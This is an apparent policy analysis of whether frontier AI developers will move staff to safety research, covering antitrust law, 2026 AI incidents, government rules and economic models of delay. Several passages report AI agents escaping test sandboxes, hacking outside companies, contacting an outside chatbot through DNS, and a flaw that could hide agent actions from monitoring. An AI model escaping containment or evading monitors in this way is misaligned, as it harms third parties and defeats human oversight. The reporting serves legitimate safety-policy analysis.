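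The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, but developers can't invoke it by themselves. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a national defence need. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. If officials judged that uncontrolled AI threatened national defence, they might in principle sponsor an agreement about security work or even staffing. The attorney general would first have to find that a less anticompetitive arrangement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose.

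Competitors may also lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The subscribers accept this, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Developers could jointly propose a bill that limits every company's research share, but they couldn't agree to observe the limit before Congress passed the bill. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Their boycott was illegal even though they meant it to influence the government.

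Until December 2024, companies could also consult federal guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to cause harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented and later said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", AI Central reports.

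The agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May. They were still working on the revision at the start of July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance specifically on AI safety cooperation, but it doesn't appear to have issued any by early December. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the AI guidance the department announced on 3 December covers how prosecutors should judge a company's own compliance programme.

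### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Read literally, this would let developers discuss a cap on capability research but wouldn't protect them if they adopted one. In a footnote, he also mentioned government mediation or waivers for coordination that would affect pace, which could cover much more. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. People who argue about the waiver are therefore sometimes discussing different proposals.

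Ferguson objected three days after the essay appeared. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation would protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express reports that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Mondaq quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging".

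Ferguson's objection is reasonable for safety standards that bind everyone. Suppose each new model needs a certificate that costs $50 million. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on one certificate, while a developer with $100 million would spend half. The larger company could also help write rules that its own models already meet. But if the leading developers agree only to move their own capability researchers to safety, they give smaller rivals time to catch up, so the objection is much weaker against such an agreement.

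Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for AI "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks called the request for a waiver a pretext for building a cartel and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly, according to Clubic. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, and Sacks's claim about motives is hard to check. But an exemption protects companies whatever their motives, so Congress would have reason to limit it even if Sacks were wrong. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse, but proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

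Several current and former officials think existing law leaves developers enough room to coordinate on safety. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division, suggested that the current framework could accommodate it. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws also cover dangerous and defective AI products. Chris Lehane of OpenAI saw no need for a waiver for his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise argues that developers have more room than the debate suggests.

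These statements conflict with Amodei's less than they seem to. Kanter was describing safety and security work, Lehane was describing conversations, and neither said that rivals could lawfully agree to cap their capability research. Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, so he would probably oppose a joint cap even if it were legal.

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without naming them, so their views aren't strong evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks.

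Congress has considered a waiver of its own. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. She linked the effort to Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the two submitted an amendment to the bill on 13 July, though it may have dealt with something other than the exemption.

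It is unclear whether the exemption survived. Congress hadn't settled the bill's final contents by 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a growing push to add controls on chip exports. PYMNTS reports that Amodei's proposal had also met resistance from lawmakers.

### The European exemption

Developers that sell in the European Union must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements that restrict competition, much as Section 1 of the Sherman Act does. Its third paragraph exempts an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only restrictions indispensable to those aims and doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Companies assess for themselves whether they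 qualify, and must prove it if someone challenges the agreement.

Article 101(3) is more open to safety arguments than the *Professional Engineers* ruling. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because society would benefit from less pollution. That agreement took products off the market, so a joint limit on the riskiest AI development might also be allowed in Europe.

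A joint redeployment would still be difficult to defend. AI developers would have to prove that they couldn't make their models equally safe by acting separately or sharing research, and that users gained enough to make up for waiting longer for better models. The washing-machine makers went on competing over price, design and efficiency, but if every leading AI developer accepted the same cap on progress, the Commission might conclude that too little competition remained.

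### What the law forbids and what uncertainty deters

American law clearly forbids a standalone agreement among developers not to hire one another's researchers, and very probably forbids a standalone agreement to cap capability research. Better guidance from the antitrust agencies wouldn't change that, because they can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed. Developers that want a binding cap need legislation or a government-sponsored agreement.

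Legal uncertainty mainly affects arrangements that a court might well uphold, such as a joint safety team or a minimum share of staff for safety. A company may abandon a lawful plan because it doesn't want to spend years defending it. Clubic reports that a federal investigation could require developers to hand over millions of pages of documents and have their executives testify. Investigators might also take the devices of several hundred employees, even if they ultimately found no wrongdoing. A developer about to go public would have a further reason to avoid an investigation.

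Guidance could remove much of this deterrent with little harm to competition. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but they would have a harder case against an arrangement the government had reviewed and accepted. Woodward has said that anyone at a frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, so it is fair to ask a company that blames antitrust law for its caution whether it has requested one.

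## The view that only a shared shock or government action will do it

Antitrust law probably stops frontier developers from agreeing to cap capability research, so a binding cap would have to come from a government. Some people conclude that developers won't move staff to safety in serious numbers until a government requires it. Others think they will do so only after an accident that frightens every developer at once.

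A shock changes what developers believe or fear but leaves them free to act as they like, whereas a government rule binds them whatever they believe.

In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a developer gets one point more by racing than by redeploying, whatever its rival does. A fine removes that advantage if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance that a regulator detects the violation) is more than one point. Such a fine works even on a developer that thinks warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated.

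A shock has to work by raising developers' estimates of the danger. In the version of the game with a shared catastrophe, a developer whose rival redeploys prefers to redeploy too once it puts the risk above 25%. Suppose an accident raises developer A's estimate from 10% to 30% and developer B's from 5% to 20%. Only A would now rather redeploy if its rival did. If A redeploys, B still expects 3.2 points from racing and 3 from redeploying, so A has to assume that B will race.

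Fear also fades, whereas a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. If the accident raises both estimates to 40%, and they fall by a tenth of their value each month without another accident, both are below 25% again after five months.

### Who makes these arguments

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in February 2026 why the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Futurism quotes him as saying that Anthropic didn't feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is an argument against acting alone, but it doesn't establish what would work instead.

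Amodei argues that legislation is needed because one careless developer can put the public at risk even if most of the others follow good safety standards, and only a law will make nearly all of them comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). His argument is about the least willing company. He doesn't say that no developer will move staff to safety work without a law, and his own company has done so twice.

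Amodei also held much of this position before the summer's accidents. In June he called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models, similar to aviation regulation, and for government power to block unsafe releases (*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, 2026).

It is harder to find anyone who says outright that only a shock will work, perhaps because it sounds like wishing for one. But a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests how the argument would go. He wrote in September that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", Axios reports. On this account, developers race because they don't yet feel the danger, and an accident would change that. If the accident were public, each developer would also know that its rivals had had the same fright. In the assurance game, where a developer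 does better by redeploying if the other is likely enough to do it too, that knowledge could be enough to get both to redeploy.

### The summer of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

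The other leading developers had also had incidents, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta's case became public on 5 August. On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. That summer was therefore about as close to a shared shock as the industry could get without a disaster.

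The responses varied a great deal:

| Developer | Response | Duration | Known staff moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July, restored one workload at a time | Engineers secured the research systems, number unknown |
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Some resources shifted to safety, number unknown |
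| OpenAI | Held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | None known |
| Anthropic | Paused some cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, most of which were back by 31 August | None announced with the pauses |
| Meta | Delayed its Muse model | Several months | None known |
| Google | No pause known | Not applicable | None known |
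| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | None known |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | None known |

OpenAI did the most, as it had the most to answer for. In its August account, it wrote that meeting its new security standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety. Some people almost certainly changed what they worked on, but outsiders don't know how many, or whether they came from capability research, so they can't say how much redeployment this was.

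OpenAI had another reason for the August pause besides the Hugging Face incident. It had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of cyber capability that its own policy calls critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A company with such a model has reason to secure its research systems even if nothing has gone wrong yet. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on the large run.

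Anthropic's case is better evidence that a shock spreads from one developer to another. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and it found incidents there. It then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. During the pauses it built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a human. It also asked outside testers to commit to a list of precautions, such as having the model probe the test environment for weaknesses before the test begins.

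These are real safety improvements, and people had to make them. However, Anthropic's account of the month after the incidents doesn't mention moving anyone between teams. The reassignment that the same post describes had happened in the spring.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had some reinforcement learning paused during August, so for a few weeks neither gained much on the other. Nobody seems to have planned the overlap. Each was dealing with its own failures and resumed when it was satisfied with its own repairs.

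Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration during testing by an outside security firm, Irregular. Zuckerberg's account of the Muse delay doesn't show that the incident caused it. Google waited four months to disclose what Gemini had done, and only did so after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Google doesn't appear to have announced a pause or a transfer of staff.

Four developers had similar accidents within a few months, and they responded very differently. The shock may have been too small to change every developer's behaviour. The agents caused an alarming security breach, but they didn't kill anyone or bring down a power grid. Still, people who believe a shock would work should say roughly how bad it would have to be, because otherwise they can explain away any accident that fails to change developers' behaviour.

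### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models got limited internet access during training. It used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. An automated monitor caught it, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, its second pause in three months.

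OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and tightened its network restrictions.

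OpenAI judged for itself when the work was good enough. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs by 23 October, when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

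That same day, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. A rival that decided in mid-October to match the pause would have been matching one that had already ended. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, and said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". The complaint is reasonable, but OpenAI had left its rivals just as poorly informed for three weeks by not announcing that training had resumed.

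No other developer is known to have paused in response. Anthropic's delay to pretraining began in November, after OpenAI had gone back to work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about that delay thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, the two companies slowed by similar amounts at different times, and neither could have counted on the other to slow down.

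OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In November it said it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the decision. Shelving a model doesn't by itself take anyone off capability research, and some capability researchers were presumably working on the replacement.

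### What remained after the pauses

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes the clearest lasting change at OpenAI, a central system that can stop any model running in the company's research within 35 seconds. Every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification, and if the system fails, requests to frontier research models stop until it is working again. OpenAI needs people to maintain the system and review the justifications, so some of the summer's emergency work has probably become permanent jobs, though a company can fill such jobs by hiring rather than reassigning staff.

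Anthropic's transfer of staff in November is the only large one that a developer has put numbers on since the summer. It came four months after the incidents, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay to training. The incidents may still have contributed, since Anthropic wrote in August that they made security more urgent than it had believed. But even if they did, they took four months to move staff at one company and aren't known to have moved many at the other three, so a shock of this kind is a weak way to get a whole industry to redeploy.

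Anthropic's spring reassignment also came before the shock, which counts against the claim that only a shock or government action will make a developer move staff. Nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts a weaker version of the view, that one developer will sometimes move people for a few months based on its own forecast, but only a shock or a law will make all developers do it for longer.

By late November, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that unreleased models had become harder to control. They were debating whether to keep some future models inside the companies or to stop training stronger ones, according to Exame. If the companies do either, it will be because of something they saw in their own laboratories. Rivals and the public may never see it, in which case it would not be a shared shock.

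### Whether a shock could speed up a race between states

An accident that shows how dangerous AI agents are also shows how useful they would be as weapons, so a government might respond to their military value even if a company responds to the danger.

The invented payoffs can show how this would work. Suppose a state gets 4 points from racing alone and 3 if both sides hold back, and it sees a 10% risk that any racing will cause a catastrophe that reduces every payoff to zero. Racing alone is then worth 3.6. After an accident, the state sees a 20% risk, but it also comes to believe that racing alone would earn 5 points if there were no catastrophe. Racing alone is now worth 4, so the state has a stronger incentive to race even though it is more frightened.

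*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why rivalry between the United States and China can easily intensify. AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is. If either fears, even mistakenly, that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may speed up its own development or become quicker to use force in a crisis.

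American politicians were already talking about a race before the summer. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Such talk continued after the accidents. On 10 August 2026, five days after Meta's incident became public, Zuckerberg published an essay that stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

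Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they warn that an American sprint could provoke it into trying. They want the United States to improve AI safety on its own and with others. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold further talks. Frightened governments may therefore both compete harder and talk more, and it is too early to tell which effect of the summer's events will last.

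### What a rule would have to fix

A government that wanted more safety work could require developers to spend a minimum share of their resources on it, set a ceiling they may not cross without adequate safeguards, or limit how fast they develop AI. Only the minimum share would directly require them to move staff to safety work, and even that would depend on how the law defined it.

The best-known proposed minimum comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A legislature that adopted this recommendation would have to define what counts, because "ethical use" could cover much work that does nothing to keep a model from escaping its sandbox.

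A share of the budget is also different from a share of the staff. Suppose a developer spends 80% of its research budget on computing power and 20% on people. If it moves a third of its researchers to safety and gives them no computing power, it has moved less than 7% of the budget. To move a third of the budget, it would have to give them a lot of computing power too, which is one reason to prefer the budget measure.

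A legal limit on AI capabilities leaves each developer to decide how to assign its staff. Amodei proposes a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would run mandatory tests, and regulators could stop a company from using a model internally as well as from selling it.

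Such a ceiling could cause more redeployment than a quota would. Suppose a developer has reached the ceiling and needs 1,200 person-months of safety work before it can go further. That would take 100 people a year, or 300 people four months. Research doesn't divide that neatly, but the developer has a reason to move people even if nobody counts them. It also loses less by moving capability researchers, because they can't take it past the ceiling until the safety work is done, and its rivals will face the same limit.

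Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers agree on a common limit until they can monitor their models better, but it is hard to measure where that limit is. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures for perplexity, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they would be. The scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

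*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea a week later. It would have the developers agree on the thresholds. It gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's metric but wants a law to set the thresholds. Without a law, the plan is a form of coordinated pacing and has the same verification and antitrust problems.

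A legal ceiling has weaknesses too. thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that Meta or Musk's xAI would find hard to game. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is a fair objection to letting one agency block models. Courts could review the agency's decisions, though a year-long review would be slow for this industry.

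The third option is to limit the pace of AI development. An earlier plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, started with an international agreement. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be better to start with domestic rules.

Amodei's version would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones for research on its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. The wait would have more effect as development sped up. With a 90-day wait, a developer that finished such a model every 180 days would have its capability researchers do half their work without the newest model, while at one that finished a model every 60 days, the newest model would never help build the next.

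A wait wouldn't necessarily shift anyone to safety work, though. Capability researchers could continue their work with an older model, as they can during Anthropic's 14-day trial.

The American government may need a new law to impose any of this. The AI Futures Project thinks it could require companies to pace development today, with little preparation. A reader replied that no law lets anyone do so. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, which shows that it can act quickly. But restricting who may use a finished model is very different from limiting how fast a company may develop the next one.

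### What governments have done so far

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest the United States has to a common standard. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

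The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on speed and no minimum for safety staff. On the day of the signing, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models, though the accord did not require this.

Trump has refused to go further. He promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. Earlier in September he had rejected calls for new guardrails, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His main reason is competition with China. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his promise that the United States will stay in the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also cited China to explain why the country couldn't pause. Axios reports that he said the Chinese wouldn't pause, and that if they pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

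Bessent's argument is reasonable against stopping American development for years while China continues, but much weaker against a rule about safety staff. Amodei also rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he still wants a speed limit. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months. A 90-day waiting period would shorten that lead by less than 90 days, because people would keep doing research with older models. But the losses would add up if the wait applied to model after model, and China's response would then matter a great deal.

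The states have done more than Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law sets how many people a developer must put on safety, and Illinois's SB 315 doesn't appear to either. These laws may indirectly move some staff to safety, since somebody has to write the framework and investigate the incidents, but a small compliance team can do much of that work.

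The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $60 billion in turnover, that is $1.8 billion, enough to pay 1,800 safety researchers $1 million each. The Act doesn't cap the pace of development or set a staffing quota, but the threat of losing the European market could have the effect of a cap if the Commission were willing to use it.

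Several federal proposals were under discussion in the autumn. OpenAI supports a framework for governing AI from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It is also open to a Senate proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, which would require safeguards for advanced models and give the federal government a role in testing and oversight, according to Asianet Newsable. A testing requirement could lead developers to move staff to safety work, but they would have little reason to do so if they could still release a model that failed.

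A federal law could also reduce what developers have to do. Anthropic drafted a bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's November proposal would leave states more room to regulate.

Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December, nearly five months after the Hugging Face incident. A new Congress meets in January, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI development are growing. If Congress legislates, the summer's accidents may move more people to safety work through the law than they did by frightening the developers.

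## How much progress redeployment costs and how much safety it buys

A developer that moves staff to safety work, for whatever reason, gives up some capability progress and gains some safety. The four views differ partly on how large the loss and the gain are.

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much progress a developer loses by moving staff to safety, or how much safety it gains. But economists have estimated how far computing power can replace researchers, and one has modelled what happens when a developer shifts computing power between research, safety and customers.

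### Whether people or chips limit research

A developer can move some researchers to safety without slowing much if it has more ideas than computing power, because those who remain will still keep every chip busy. If it has spare chips and too few people to design experiments, it loses progress with nearly every researcher it moves.

Economists measure how easily firms can substitute computing power for researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, firms raise their ratio of computing power to researchers by σ%. The two are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, a developer needs them in fixed proportions, so extra chips add nothing without extra people.

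Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from wages, headcounts and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gives 2.58, which would make computing power a good replacement for people. The other gives −0.10. Elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

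Suppose, for example, that research effort is (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where K and L are computing power and labour relative to their starting levels, and p is (σ − 1)/σ. The equal weights are made up for this example. A developer moves a fifth of its capability researchers to safety but keeps all its research chips on capabilities. If σ is 2.58, research effort falls by about 10%. If σ is zero, it falls by 20% when researchers and chips were in balance beforehand. It doesn't fall at all if the developer started with a quarter more researchers than its chips could support. If the developer also moves a fifth of the research chips, effort falls by 20% whatever σ is.

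The two estimates differ because the first counts computing power, while the second counts experiments close in size to a company's largest models. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like they substituted it for researchers. But their largest models grew so fast that the price of one experiment near that size rose faster than wages, so the same data no longer look like substitution in the second estimate.

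Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, and their data can't show which is. They had only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts mix researchers with other staff. They also had no figures for research computing power at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, one of the two inputs the second version is supposed to compare.

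The first estimate isn't very stable either. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowered it to 0.89, below 1. This hardly matters for a developer moving a fifth of its researchers, because effort in the example would fall by 11% instead of 10%. Only an elasticity near zero changes the answer much, and then the loss depends on which input was scarce to begin with.

Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. A developer can probably learn more from its own records than from these estimates. If its experiments routinely wait for chips, it can spare some researchers for safety work.

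### When AI agents do much of the research

Whitfill and Wu count both human researchers and AI agents, which run on chips, as research labour, and assume that an agent can do everything a researcher can. Suppose a developer has 1,000 capability researchers and its agents do the work of 4,000 more. Moving 200 people to safety would then cut its capability research labour by 4%, even though they make up 20% of the human researchers. Moving a fifth of its computing power would slow capability progress far more, since it would leave less for both agents and experiments.

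For now, a developer can't assume that AI agents will make up for the staff it moves to safety. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI improves, the human share of tasks shrinks, but the tasks left to people can still slow down the rest. If a developer relies on 50 people to decide which large training runs are worth the money, moving 25 of them could slow it badly, however many agents it has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that running more agents without more people adds less and less to research.

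Automation means that moving most researchers to safety slows progress less than it used to, but moving a few of them slows it much more. Those few are likely to be senior people with good judgement about experiments, who are also the people safety teams most want.

Automation could also increase the progress lost to a delay. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if AI labour grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill, from three areas of AI research, that AI labour would grow fast enough. The estimates rest on limited data, and the gains from automation aren't yet large enough to start this acceleration.

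### How many months a smaller research share costs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a formula for the delay. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that keeps its research share constant gets through the period in *T* months, where

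e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here *x* is the research share the developer chooses, and *x*₀ is the share at full speed, 50%. *T*₀ is the length of the period at full speed, 18 months. The exponent ε describes how strongly the pace of research responds to computing power. Gan sets it at 0.5, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace. The monthly growth rate of research capacity when the share stays the same is γ. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months, so with ε at 0.5, research capacity doubles every twelve months and γ is ln 2/12, or about 0.058.

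The formula works because finishing takes the same total research at any speed. At full speed, the developer accumulates e^(γT₀) − 1, or about 1.83 units, in 18 months. If it halves its research share, its capacity at any date falls to 1/√2 of the full-speed level, so it needs as long as a full-speed developer would take to accumulate √2 times as much research, or 2.59 units. That takes 22.1 months, when e^(γT) reaches 3.59.

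| Research share | Length of the period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 months | none |
| 45% | 18.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 40% | 19.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 12.5% | 26.6 months | 8.6 months |

Halving the research share delays completion by 4.1 months, less than a quarter of the original period, partly because half the computing power still allows 71% of the pace. That slower pace alone would cause a delay of 7.5 months, but computing power keeps growing, so the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Better models also speed up research, tenfold over the period in Gan's scenario, but the formula leaves this out because it depends on the capability a developer has reached, not the date.

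A cut to 40% delays the developer by about five and a half weeks over the whole period, close to the seven weeks that the typical AI model has spent at the top of Epoch AI's index. A short redeployment causes a much smaller delay. If the developer halves its research share for only the first three months, it is 25 days behind schedule at the end of the cut, according to the same model used for the 40% estimate. By the end of the period it is only ten days behind, because its larger stock of chips lets it make up the missing research faster. The same cut in months 15 to 18 delays completion by 24 days.

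The capability lost per day of delay also depends on timing. At full speed, Gan's developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second. In that scenario, redeploying early sacrifices much less capability than redeploying late, though managers are more likely to feel the need late.

The formula describes a shift of computing power rather than staff. A cut from 50% to 40% removes a fifth of the chips used for capability research, and the closest staffing equivalent would be to move a fifth of the capability researchers along with those chips. A developer that moves only people might lose more or less progress than the table indicates, depending on which input limits its research.

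The inputs are also illustrative. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed ε instead of estimating it. A company that halved its research share would lose 5.4 months if ε were 1 and 2.9 months if it were 0.3. The formula helps explain why a company might lose weeks instead of months from a modest cut, but it isn't useful for predicting how much time any real company would lose.

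### Diminishing returns to safety work

Gan assumes that safety learning also responds weakly to extra resources. Half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a developer learns something just by studying the models it has in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, which starts at 5%. Doubling the share speeds up learning by about 20%, and quadrupling it speeds up learning by 50%.

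In the model, safety knowledge reduces every later risk by the same proportion. A year's learning with no computing power dedicated to safety would lower later risks to about 60% of what they would be without that learning. Dedicating 5% of computing power to safety would lower them to 36%, and dedicating 20% would lower them to 21%. Each increase removes about two fifths of the remaining risk, but going from 5% to 20% takes three times as many additional chips as going from zero to 5%.

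If the developer doubles its safety share from 5% to 10% by taking five points from capability research, it finishes about 18 days later and learns about safety a fifth faster in the meantime. Raising the share to 20% in the same way delays it by about two months. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much danger there is and how far safety research can reduce it. Gan's estimate of that reduction relies on a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Nobody has measured this, and if safety research is much less productive than that, the same redeployment achieves much less.

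Anthropic's safety share may be near the low end of this range. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the company's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate relied on rough labels, and one week may not be typical.

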